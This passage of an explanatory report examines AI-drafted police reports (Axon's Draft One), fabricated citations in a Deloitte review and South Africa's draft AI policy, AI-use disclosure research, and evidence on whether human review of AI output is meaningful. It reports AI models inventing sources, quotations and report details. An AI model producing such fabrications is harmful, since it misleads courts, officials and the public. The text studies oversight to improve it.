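The missing notes can make the comparison misleading. Suppose the stored draft of a traffic report includes the sentence "The driver was unsteady on his feet", and the final report keeps it. A comparison would credit the sentence to the model. But the officer might have said it on camera or dictated it afterwards as a note, or the model might have inferred it from the driver's remark that he was tired. The recording can show whether the officer said it on camera. If not, only the officer's notes could show whether the sentence was an eyewitness's observation or the model's invention, and nobody kept them.

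If the audit trail shows that the officer added no notes, the AI is much more likely to have invented the detail. If the officer did add notes, Californian agencies could settle the question by saving them with the draft. The law does not require this, and officers might write more guarded notes if defence lawyers could read them.

Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This seems fair, since the officer hasn't yet corrected it, but it limits how a lawyer can use a mistake in the draft against the officer. The law's definition of AI covers systems that write narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an ordinary chatbot that an officer types notes into and whose answer the officer pastes into a report.

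Few people outside the courts will see any of this, because California exempts police narratives from its public records law. In other states, people can request the reports but may have to pay large fees. Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 that, according to EFF, requires AI-written reports to carry a disclaimer and an officer to certify that they checked the report for accuracy.

Some prosecutors have gone further than either state. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI's help. That avoids having to work out who wrote what, but only if officers tell the truth about how they wrote their reports.

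### How much do officers change?

There appears to be no public figure for how much officers change the reports that Draft One drafts, although Axon is well placed to calculate one. According to Axon's *FAQ* (2025), for agencies in a data-sharing programme, a language model compares each draft with the report the officer submitted, and Axon stores a summary of the edits for up to seven years. Officers add physical evidence, what witnesses and suspects said or did, and legal details such as charges, among other things. The FAQ does not give the share of words that officers change or the share of drafts that they submit unchanged.

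Axon published this document in June 2025, a month before EFF reported that agencies had no record of the original drafts. The company could therefore study how officers corrected its product's drafts, but a police chief could not see what an officer had corrected in a particular report.

Officers will probably edit Draft One's reports less in future, even if they read them just as carefully. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a plan for Draft One to learn each agency's preferred style from earlier pairs of drafts and final reports. Draft One will adopt a rule only if the same kind of edit appears in more than 60% of an agency's pairs, and it will delete the pairs within six hours. If this works, officers will no longer have to make the routine edits. An agency that still requires changes to 10% of the words would then push careful officers to alter sentences that were already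 right.

Indirect evidence comes from a trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and Matthew Barter, a police lieutenant there, tested whether Draft One made officers faster and found no meaningful time savings. Barter told Proof News that officers had probably spent the time checking and correcting the drafts, which would be good for accuracy. He also thought that there was "a lot less thinking to do", and that this made the work feel faster to officers.

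Axon claims that Draft One saved 2.2 million minutes across its first 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes per report. If this figure and the trial's result are both right for their own agencies, the difference could partly reflect how thoroughly officers check the drafts. An agency that saves a lot of time may have efficient officers, or officers who sign without reading, and neither the trial nor Axon's total shows which.

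### What supervisors notice

A supervisor normally approves a police report before it becomes final, so a second person might catch what the officer missed. Adams et al. tested this with 92 supervisors who had approved reports for an average of nearly 22 years. The supervisors rated 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Draft One.

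The supervisors did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of report apart (an AUC of 0.50). They rated the AI reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, but approved both kinds at the same rate of about 22%.

The accuracy result is less certain than the finding about detection. It is statistically significant (p = 0.038), but Adams et al. tested six qualities, and testing several makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. All six estimates were worse for AI. If the ratings were independent, all six would point in the same direction by chance about once in 32 times. But the ratings are probably not independent, because the same person rated each report on all six qualities, and someone who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything.

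The ACLU took the ratings as a sign that experienced supervisors recognise worse reports, but Adams et al. were less reassured because the supervisors approved those reports anyway. The supervisors also rated the AI reports as less complete, which makes sense because the model works only from audio, but this didn't affect their decisions. In their own departments, unlike in the experiment, supervisors would know the officer and could ask questions. Still, the experiment suggests that a supervisor's approval adds little information about whether a person or a model chose the words, so agencies need the notice and the stored draft to establish that.

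### Invented sources in official reports

Police reports describe recorded events. Policy papers and consultants' reports rely mostly on published sources, which makes one kind of failure much easier for an outsider to find.

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

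The published version did not mention AI. A corrected version, released in October, disclosed that the team had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department had licensed and hosted. The correction cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations had not changed.

Readers learned from the late disclosure which model the team had used, but not whether it had produced the false references, and Deloitte did not publicly blame the AI for them. Deloitte had delivered the review, and the department had accepted and published it, before an outsider checked the footnotes. Each organisation could have assumed that the other had checked them.

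South Africa's government had a similar embarrassment in April 2026, when it withdrew its draft policy on AI after people found that at least six of the draft's 67 sources were false. Whoever approved the draft may have read it carefully and thought hard about the policy, but they cannot have looked up all the sources.

A spot check would probably have been enough. If a reviewer picks 10 of the 67 references at random and tries to find them, the chance of picking at least one of the six false ones is 64%. With 20 references, it is 89%. At three minutes each, checking 20 takes an hour, and checking all 67 takes less than three and a half. A government could require this check in its contracts and publishing rules, and ask the person who did it to sign a statement saying so. That statement would be easier to test than a general one that someone reviewed the document, because anyone can repeat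 the check.

A model can cite a real paper for a finding that isn't in it, so a reviewer who confirms that every source exists still hasn't shown that the sources support the claims.

### Public registers of government AI

Some governments also publish lists of the AI systems they use. The United Kingdom has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that central government departments have to use for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Each record on the government's website names the organisation that owns the tool and describes its purpose, data and risks, how people are supposed to review its output, and how someone can appeal.

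US federal agencies have published yearly inventories of their AI uses under a 2020 executive order, which Congress later backed with a law. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and the inventories don't cover state or local government. Most American police officers work for cities and counties, so their use of Draft One would not appear in them.

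These registers describe systems. A citizen can learn from them that a benefits office uses software to sort applications and that a caseworker makes the final decision. The entry would be the same whether the caseworker studied the application for half an hour or accepted the software's ranking in five seconds. To find out which happened, the citizen would need the record of that decision, including what the software recommended, what the caseworker saw and whether they changed anything.

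The registers also tend to miss ordinary writing. A general chatbot that helps an analyst draft a briefing note may not influence any decision directly enough to need a British record, even though the minister may base a decision on the note. An inventory might mention that the ministry's staff have a chatbot, but it would not list the notes they wrote with it.

Governments could connect the two kinds of record with little extra work. A document drafted with a registered system could include the system's register number, the reviewing official's name and the date. Readers could then look up what the system does and would know whom to ask about the document. California's law already requires police reports to name the program and carry the officer's signature, so agencies there would only need a public page describing the program and their settings for it. Agencies using Draft One could use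 the page to report whether they had turned on the planted errors.

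## Why are disclosures often missing or wrong?

Publishers, universities and governments mostly depend on people to report their own use of AI, and many never do. He and Bu found a disclosure in only 0.1% of papers from leading journals, and most King's Business School students who used AI skipped a mandatory declaration. Some people choose not to disclose what the AI did, while others are willing to but misremember it. Better logs could help authors who forget where an idea came from, but deliberate concealment needs a different solution, such as a promise not to punish honesty.

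### The price of telling

People who disclose that they used AI tend to be trusted less. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, investors, legal analysts and hiring managers. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when they disclosed it (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

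Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. Evaluators who often used AI also lost trust, although the effect was slightly smaller for evaluators with a positive view of technology. Schilke and Reimann think that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate.

Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, and Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy. For the individual, that depends on the risk of exposure. If disclosure lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20%, and exposure would lower it by 40% (an invented figure), staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Detectors often miss AI text that someone has disguised, so the chance may be well below that for a careful person.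 Schilke and Reimann suggest that strict enforcement with detectors could motivate people to comply, but it would also produce false accusations.

Some people don't disclose AI use because a label can't show how little the AI did. In *Unspectacular Feed*, a study of AI images on social media, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a creator who had used AI to fit magazine pictures into a layout. The creator didn't disclose this for fear that viewers would see an AI label, assume AI had made the whole post, and scroll past. Another creator described a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours.

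### Abstracts that readers trusted more

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found that information about AI use could be associated with higher trust. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, edit the abstracts of 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT and write a new abstract for each from the rest of the paper. Sixty-nine readers with relevant expertise then rated abstracts on several scales from −2 to +2. About half knew which version they were reading, and the others had to guess.

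Those who guessed were right 35 times out of 98, about what chance would produce. Their trust ratings were also lower, by a wide margin for two of the three kinds of abstract:

| Abstract | Trust when guessing | Trust when told |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI from the paper | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that transparency itself raised trust, even for abstracts written entirely by AI. The table only partly supports this, since the rating for those abstracts barely changed. The researchers also compared the groups by checking which averages differed reliably from zero, which is weaker evidence than directly testing the difference between the groups.

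The readers' explanations suggest why knowing the source might help. Those who had to guess searched the text for signs of AI and often misread them. One thought a human author's complicated phrases were "most likely generated by an LLM". Those who knew the source paid more attention to whether the abstract reported results. When the informed readers saw all three versions of an abstract side by side, 55% preferred the AI-edited one, while the guessing group had no clear favourite.

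### Labels on news

News readers mostly react badly to AI labels. In experiments, people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled AI-generated, even if the headlines were true. Altay and Gilardi, who ran one of these experiments, traced the reaction to readers' assumption that AI had produced the whole story without supervision.

If that is the cause, a more detailed label should help. Prajod, Cools and colleagues tested this in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) with 40 readers and a fictional news outlet. Some articles had no notice, some had one line about AI, and some had a paragraph that described what the AI had done, stated that journalists had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

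Only the detailed, paragraph-long notice lowered trust and made readers less willing to subscribe. It may have made light AI use look heavier, since even for articles that the AI had barely changed, it listed "content structuring, language refinement, and fact-check suggestions". Everyone read the articles without notices first, which may have affected the ratings, but that wouldn't easily explain why the one-line notice had neither effect.

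About two thirds of the readers still preferred the detailed notice. Both kinds of notice led readers to check an article's source more often, although in interviews they attributed this more to interest in the topic than to distrust. A publisher might welcome the extra checking, but the drop in subscriptions gives EU newspapers a commercial reason to leave the label off, which they can do after a proper review.

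Labels can also change how people see unlabelled content. LeeYouk cites an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. If most people follow a labelling rule, others could therefore benefit more from breaking it.

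### Why the results differ

Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person or firm that had used AI, while Akpinar and colleagues asked about a text and the research behind it, so there was no author who could seem lazy. An experiment by Rae, which Akpinar and colleagues cite, fits this explanation. Readers trusted the quality of a text about equally whatever its label, but thought creators labelled as using AI were less qualified and had made less effort.

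People also made different assumptions when nothing was disclosed. A client who hears nothing about AI may assume that the designer did the work, so disclosure is bad news. Akpinar's guessing group had been told to look for AI, so they were suspicious without disclosure. Disclosure often reassured the informed readers, because two of the three kinds of abstract came from a human author.

The audience may also matter, since all of Akpinar's readers had used language models and many regarded AI editing as normal in their field. But familiarity with AI probably isn't the whole explanation, because Schilke and Reimann found that it did not remove the penalty.

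If suspicion is the main factor, disclosing AI use will harm authors less as people start to suspect AI everywhere, and authors who used none will have more need to say so. This explanation is still untested, because none of these experiments varied both the reader's suspicion and whether the reader was judging a person or a text.

### Students who keep it to themselves

Students have another reason not to disclose AI use, because the person who reads the disclosure also gives the grade. *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI* (Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 97 college students who used AI in their academic work. Nine always disclosed their AI use and nine never did. Of the 88 who did not always disclose it, 54% feared that others would judge them, 44% feared a penalty, and 39% wanted an advantage over their classmates.

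Bans on AI explain little of this. Of the 97 students, 52 had permission to use AI and only 18 did not (the rest were unsure or gave another answer). Only nine students in the whole survey always disclosed their use, so at least 43 of the 52 with permission sometimes did not. Some may not have been required to disclose it. Two thirds of those who did not always disclose compared AI to tools such as Grammarly, which few people would think of declaring.

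One student whom Adnin and colleagues interviewed cited ChatGPT in a course whose instructor had explicitly approved it, but hid it in courses where the rules were unclear. Another student hid her use from friends as well, because she considered it a trick they did not know about. The researchers recruited some participants by word of mouth, so the percentages may not hold for students in general.

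Some researchers also decide for themselves what needs disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which possible reasons for not disclosing AI use included that researchers themselves judged the use appropriate and that AI had become normal. These researchers may not feel they are hiding anything.

### 60% or 90%?

*Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, University of Chicago) reports a survey of 338 students about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60% said they used AI, and 90% said the average student did. In the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, Kale attributes the gap to social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good, even in an anonymous survey.

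If students hiding their own AI use were the whole explanation, the true share of users would be about 90%, and a third of them (30 out of every 90) would have denied it. If students simply overestimate how much others use AI, the true share could be 60% without anyone having lied. The Hechinger Report compares this with research showing that students often overestimate how much their peers drink. A second survey, of 98 undergraduates, mostly supported the first explanation. Students said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work, but these were opinions about why other people might lie.

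The wording of the question also matters. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of respondents believed that "the average student" uses AI. This is compatible with 60% of students using AI, because the average student would then be a user. The university's account instead treats both figures as estimates of the same share. The survey is therefore good evidence that students associate AI use with shame, but weaker evidence of how many conceal it.

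In a spring 2026 survey at another American university, 84% of students said they used AI at least once a week (Henricksen and Gallagher, *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally*, 2026). This doesn't settle the matter, because students there may use AI more or may find it easier to admit.

### People who cannot remember

Even people who want to be honest have to remember what they did. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 adults to suggest solutions to everyday problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each participant produced 40 ideas of a few words, then wrote a sentence about each one. Participants took half of the ideas and half of the sentences from a chatbot and produced the rest alone. About six days later, they read the sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working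 on, they said whether AI had helped with the idea and with the wording.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |

Memory was worst for mixed work. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, people claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, so they were less accurate than if they had guessed at random. Writing the sentence seems to have made the idea feel like theirs.

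The participants did not notice how often they were wrong. Their confidence in these cases averaged 80 out of 100, compared with 85 for work they had done entirely alone, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. A confident declaration is therefore poor evidence of where an idea came from.

People made mistakes in both directions. When the person had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, as with the findings in the briefing note, people credited AI with their own idea 36% of the time. Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and found that when people guessed, they tended to claim ideas as their own and attribute sentences to the AI.

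Some authors may have had an idea from a chatbot months earlier and remember it as their own. This could help explain why most disclosures in computer science papers mention editing and few mention ideas. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The experiment probably made remembering harder than it usually is. People switched between working alone and with AI dozens of times in about 75 minutes, on problems they had no stake in. The test also showed them the sentences but not the original ideas. But it took place only six days after the work, while authors often have to fill in a disclosure form months later.

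### Signing text that feels like someone else's

Some people sign text that they know is not theirs. In the first of two experiments in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), by Draxler and colleagues, 30 people made postcards from New York to post on a website. They wrote one themselves, edited one that an AI had written, chose one from three AI texts, and accepted one AI text as it was. They felt that the AI texts belonged more to the AI than to them, but at most seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field for any of these cards.

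In the second experiment, 96 people each received two finished postcards, one from an AI ghostwriter and the other supposedly from a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time they chose the author from a list that included the AI and Sasha. Seventy-one (74%) credited the AI and 79 credited Sasha. In the most similar part of the first experiment, 23% credited the AI.

The list probably helped by showing people that they could answer with an AI, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the participants and what they knew about the ghostwriter. The stakes were also low, since few people expect a disclosure on a postcard. Several participants saw the AI as a tool, and one worried that friends would be offended by the lack of effort.

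The loss of ownership also occurs with writing other than postcards and with later models. In the experiment *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people felt less ownership of their writing with AI help than without it, by an average of 1.03 points for one kind of help and 0.85 for the other. Adapting the AI to the writer restored about 0.43 points.

A false declaration looks the same whether the author hid the AI's part, forgot it or didn't think it counted. An institution therefore needs other evidence before it treats the author as dishonest.

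### Rules that make accurate disclosure easier

A safe harbour is a rule that no one can lose a mark, a publication or a job just for disclosing honestly. It would address the concern of the 44% of Adnin's non-disclosers who feared a penalty, and the interviews suggest that clear permission helps. It would do less for the 54% who feared judgement. LeeYouk notes that Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust even when it was mandatory, so a teacher might follow the rule and still think less of the student.

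Teachers could limit this by grading the work before reading the declaration. No study described here has tested whether grading first or offering a safe harbour leads to more honest disclosures. A safe harbour also needs an exception for forbidden uses, and students would have to know exactly which uses those are.

Schilke and Reimann also suggest making AI use normal at work. They think this could soften the penalty, but they have not tested it. Colleges tried something similar with alcohol by telling students that most of their peers drank moderately, and some public health officials say heavy drinking declined. To do this for AI, a college would first need a trustworthy figure for student AI use, which the Chicago survey does not provide.

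There is better evidence for asking specific questions. The DAISY form produced more complete statements than authors wrote unaided, and more people credited the AI when Draxler and colleagues put it on a list. LeeYouk had 15 creators mark the parts of an image that AI had changed and explain why, and the creators reported that this let them describe their work precisely. Viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust the picture more, which is reasonable, since an honest account of how someone made a picture does not mean the event in it happened.

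Nobody has checked such answers against a log, and a specific question can make a wrong memory look precise. Judging by Prajod's results, readers may also react badly to the detail that editors need. A journal could collect the full answers privately, publish one line, and provide the rest on request. Most of Prajod's readers who preferred the one-line notice wanted more detail to be available on demand.

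The obvious solution to faulty memory is to record the AI's part at the time. Zindulka and colleagues recommend this, but they did not test whether a chat history would correct the mistakes, because they deliberately gave their participants none. Xiao's informal trial of a request log did not test this either. A straightforward test would be to repeat the memory experiment and give half the participants their saved chats.

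Until someone does that, a short note after each session seems a sensible habit. "The model suggested the second argument; I found the sources" takes a few seconds and records who came up with the idea, which is what people forget most. Zindulka and colleagues also suggest using AI either throughout a piece of work or not at all, because people remembered mixed work worst. That is harder to follow, and it would rule out arrangements like the analyst's, in which the person has the findings and the model writes them up.

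## What does a record prove about human oversight?

Organisations that use AI often reassure people that a human reviewed the result. This can mean that a named person approved it, that someone examined it, or that someone's judgement could have changed it. A signature is good evidence of approval but poor evidence of the other two.

### Approved, examined, or able to change

Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends whether to grant each claim. A caseworker confirms or overrules the recommendation before the applicant receives a letter.

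| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone approved the decision | A particular person accepted this decision before the letter went out | A dated entry linking the caseworker's account to the exact decision | The entry is later than the letter |
| Someone examined it | The caseworker compared the recommendation with the applicant's documents | Notes on the case, a question to the applicant, a good explanation afterwards | The caseworker never opened the documents |
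| Someone's judgement could have changed it | The caseworker had the authority, time and information to overrule the software, and would have done so if it was wrong | Errors that caseworkers caught in other cases or in a test | Caseworkers need a manager's permission to disagree |

One caseworker can approve a decision without examining it, while another can study the documents, conclude that the software is wrong, and still confirm its recommendation because only a manager may overrule it.

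The third claim describes *meaningful oversight*, which is human review that can change the outcome and does so when the outcome is wrong. It is the hardest claim to prove because it concerns what would have happened if the software had made a mistake. If the software was right about this applicant, even a complete file cannot show that the reviewer would have corrected a mistake. That evidence has to come from other cases or from a test.

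### What courts and regulators accept

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in 2017, when they wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

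A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it told her the score and outlined the method but kept the weighting secret, and it argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played "a determining role" in whether people got credit (CJEU, 2023). The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

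A lender's employee may have signed all of those refusals. The ruling depended on how strongly the lenders relied on the score, so statistics on outcomes can matter more than the signatures.

Uber lost a similar argument before an appeal court in Amsterdam in April 2023. It had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and claimed that a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that Uber did not show that these investigations were much more than symbolic. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding. A lower court had accepted Uber's account of its human reviewers, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

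CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, announced that the Dutch authority had fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts without any human intervention. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers and took six years to decide.

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and allow more automation than the old ones. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a permissive system with safeguards.

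The draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, lists what the human should do or have:

- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

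An organisation can document authority and training once for all its staff. The first and last items must happen in every case, and the ICO states that occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human was involved, whereas the EU's code on AI-generated text makes a record for each text optional. The guidance may change, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November.

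The ICO found that many employers treated a person's click as a human decision when recruiting. Most employers told the regulator that their software only supported hiring managers, who reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that, in practice, managers often focused on the high scorers. In its case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

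The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked on each one. The successful candidates in the same process did get a human decision. An employer's statement that "a hiring manager reviews applications" could therefore be true of the people it hired but mislead those it rejected. British employers now have less reason to exaggerate human review, because they may let software reject candidates if they apply the legal safeguards.

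Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse its output. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, described in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the whole group of obligations that includes Article 14.

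Even when Article 14 applies, compliance with it will mostly support the claim that someone could have changed the result. A system with a working override button complies with that part of the rule even if nobody presses it.

### Signatures, minutes, edits and overrides

Organisations usually point to four signs that a review took place, and each is weaker than it looks.

A signature identifies who accepts responsibility and may discourage carelessness, but people can sign without checking anything, as officers can with Draft One.

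The time a document was open is better evidence that someone did not review it than that they did. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word briefing note takes four minutes to read. If the log shows that the minister's adviser opened it for 40 seconds, the adviser did not read it all. If the log shows 40 minutes, the adviser may have checked every source or left the note open while doing something else. A rule requiring at least five minutes would mostly lead people to leave the file open for longer.

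A record of edits can't show whether a reviewer checked a draft that needed no changes. If two reviewers receive the same correct draft, and one compares every claim with its source while the other approves it unread, both leave zero edits.

A record of edits can show whether a reviewer was careful, but only if it covers many drafts and some of them contain errors. If one draft in ten has an error and a careful reviewer corrects 90% of these, that reviewer will change 9% of all drafts. The chance of the reviewer leaving 50 drafts untouched is 0.91^50, or less than 1%, so 50 untouched drafts would be strong evidence of carelessness. If only one draft in a hundred has an error, the same reviewer will change 0.9% of drafts, and the chance of 50 untouched drafts rises to 64%. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, the edit record therefore becomes less informative about how carefully people check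 their work.

The override rate, or how often people reject the software's recommendation, doesn't show whether their review improves decisions. Suppose the benefits software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One caseworker overrules those 50. Another overrules 50 at random, of which two or three are wrong. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first has corrected every mistake, while the second has left about 47 in place and created about 47 new ones. Applicants would have been better off without the second caseworker's review.

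To interpret the rate, the office needs to know which recommendations were wrong, and it should calculate the rate separately for each kind of recommendation. In the ICO's case study, a manager who rejected several green candidates but overturned no red ratings might have a respectable overall rate even though no one had reviewed the red candidates.

### People who follow wrong advice

A reviewer can have full authority, enough time and good intentions, and still accept the software's mistakes. Psychologists call this automation bias.

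Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice.

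The comparison group also had AI help, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice. The experiment does not show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done without AI, only that 20 hours of training did not let them make up for the AI's errors.

Hiring may be more vulnerable, since there is often no single right answer to check against. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates of different races with similar qualifications. People who worked alone, or with a simulated AI that had no racial preference, chose each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant. A record of these choices would show that a person made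 every final decision and was free to disagree with the AI.

In the experiment by Adams et al., police supervisors likewise approved AI-drafted reports as often as others, although they rated them less accurate.

Reliance on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need later. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI did not make the developers significantly faster on average, and it impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, which people need to find faults in programs written by AI.

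### Recording the person's judgement first

Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's can limit this influence. The record then contains their first answer, the AI's answer and their final one. If the benefits office used this method on 200 claims, it might find that caseworkers initially disagreed with the software on 30, then switched to its answer on 24 and kept their own on six. It could then check whether the caseworker or the software was right in each of those 30 cases. With the ordinary method, the office would see the six overrides but not the other 24 disagreements.

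Experiments on this design have had encouraging but mixed results. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people AI advice, requiring some of them to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These requirements reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an office that chose software by staff satisfaction might remove the requirements.

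In *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found a drawback to recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Radiologists who did this were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. People may become attached to an answer once they have written it down, in which case the method replaces a bias toward the AI's answer with a bias toward their own.

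A first answer is good evidence that the person had a view of the case, although a hurried caseworker could enter a guess. First answers are harder to collect for writing, because few people would draft a whole briefing note just to compare it with the AI's version. An analyst could still list the main findings in order of importance before asking for a draft. If the model then put the third finding first, the list would show that the emphasis had changed, and the analyst would have to decide whether to keep the change.

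### More work, the same number of reviewers

All these methods take time, and AI increases the amount of work that needs checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

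| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The total volume grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to handle. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of human-reviewed pull requests with a written comment fell from 44% (39 out of 89) before the change to 31% afterwards.

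Anyone who only checked whether a person had approved a change would have missed most of this. The company's chosen measure, the number of accepted pull requests, did not show it either.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers who adopted AI did not have a larger share of reversals. This may mean that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or that the automated reviewers were good substitutes. But He and colleagues point out that such measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality, but that does not rule out harm.

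It was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains in output. But the pressure on reviewers isn't unique to it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular open-source projects, though maintainers may have inspected some of them without leaving a comment. This is the same problem as with the careful reviewer and the correct draft. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people had made with AI were closed without explicit review, and contributors with little responsibility for the code got theirs approved faster than core members did.

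Reviewers are also turning to AI for help. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers it studied had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Many needed it because they had difficulty keeping up, but the study found no evidence that AI review removes this difficulty. A reviewer who approves a change after reading an AI's summary has examined the summary, but not necessarily the change. If the AI that wrote the code introduced a fault and the summary omits it, the reviewer has little chance of noticing it.

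### A test with known mistakes

A *planted-error test* is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors. Testers put known mistakes into the work under review and count how many the reviewers find. Draft One's planted errors are too absurd for this purpose.

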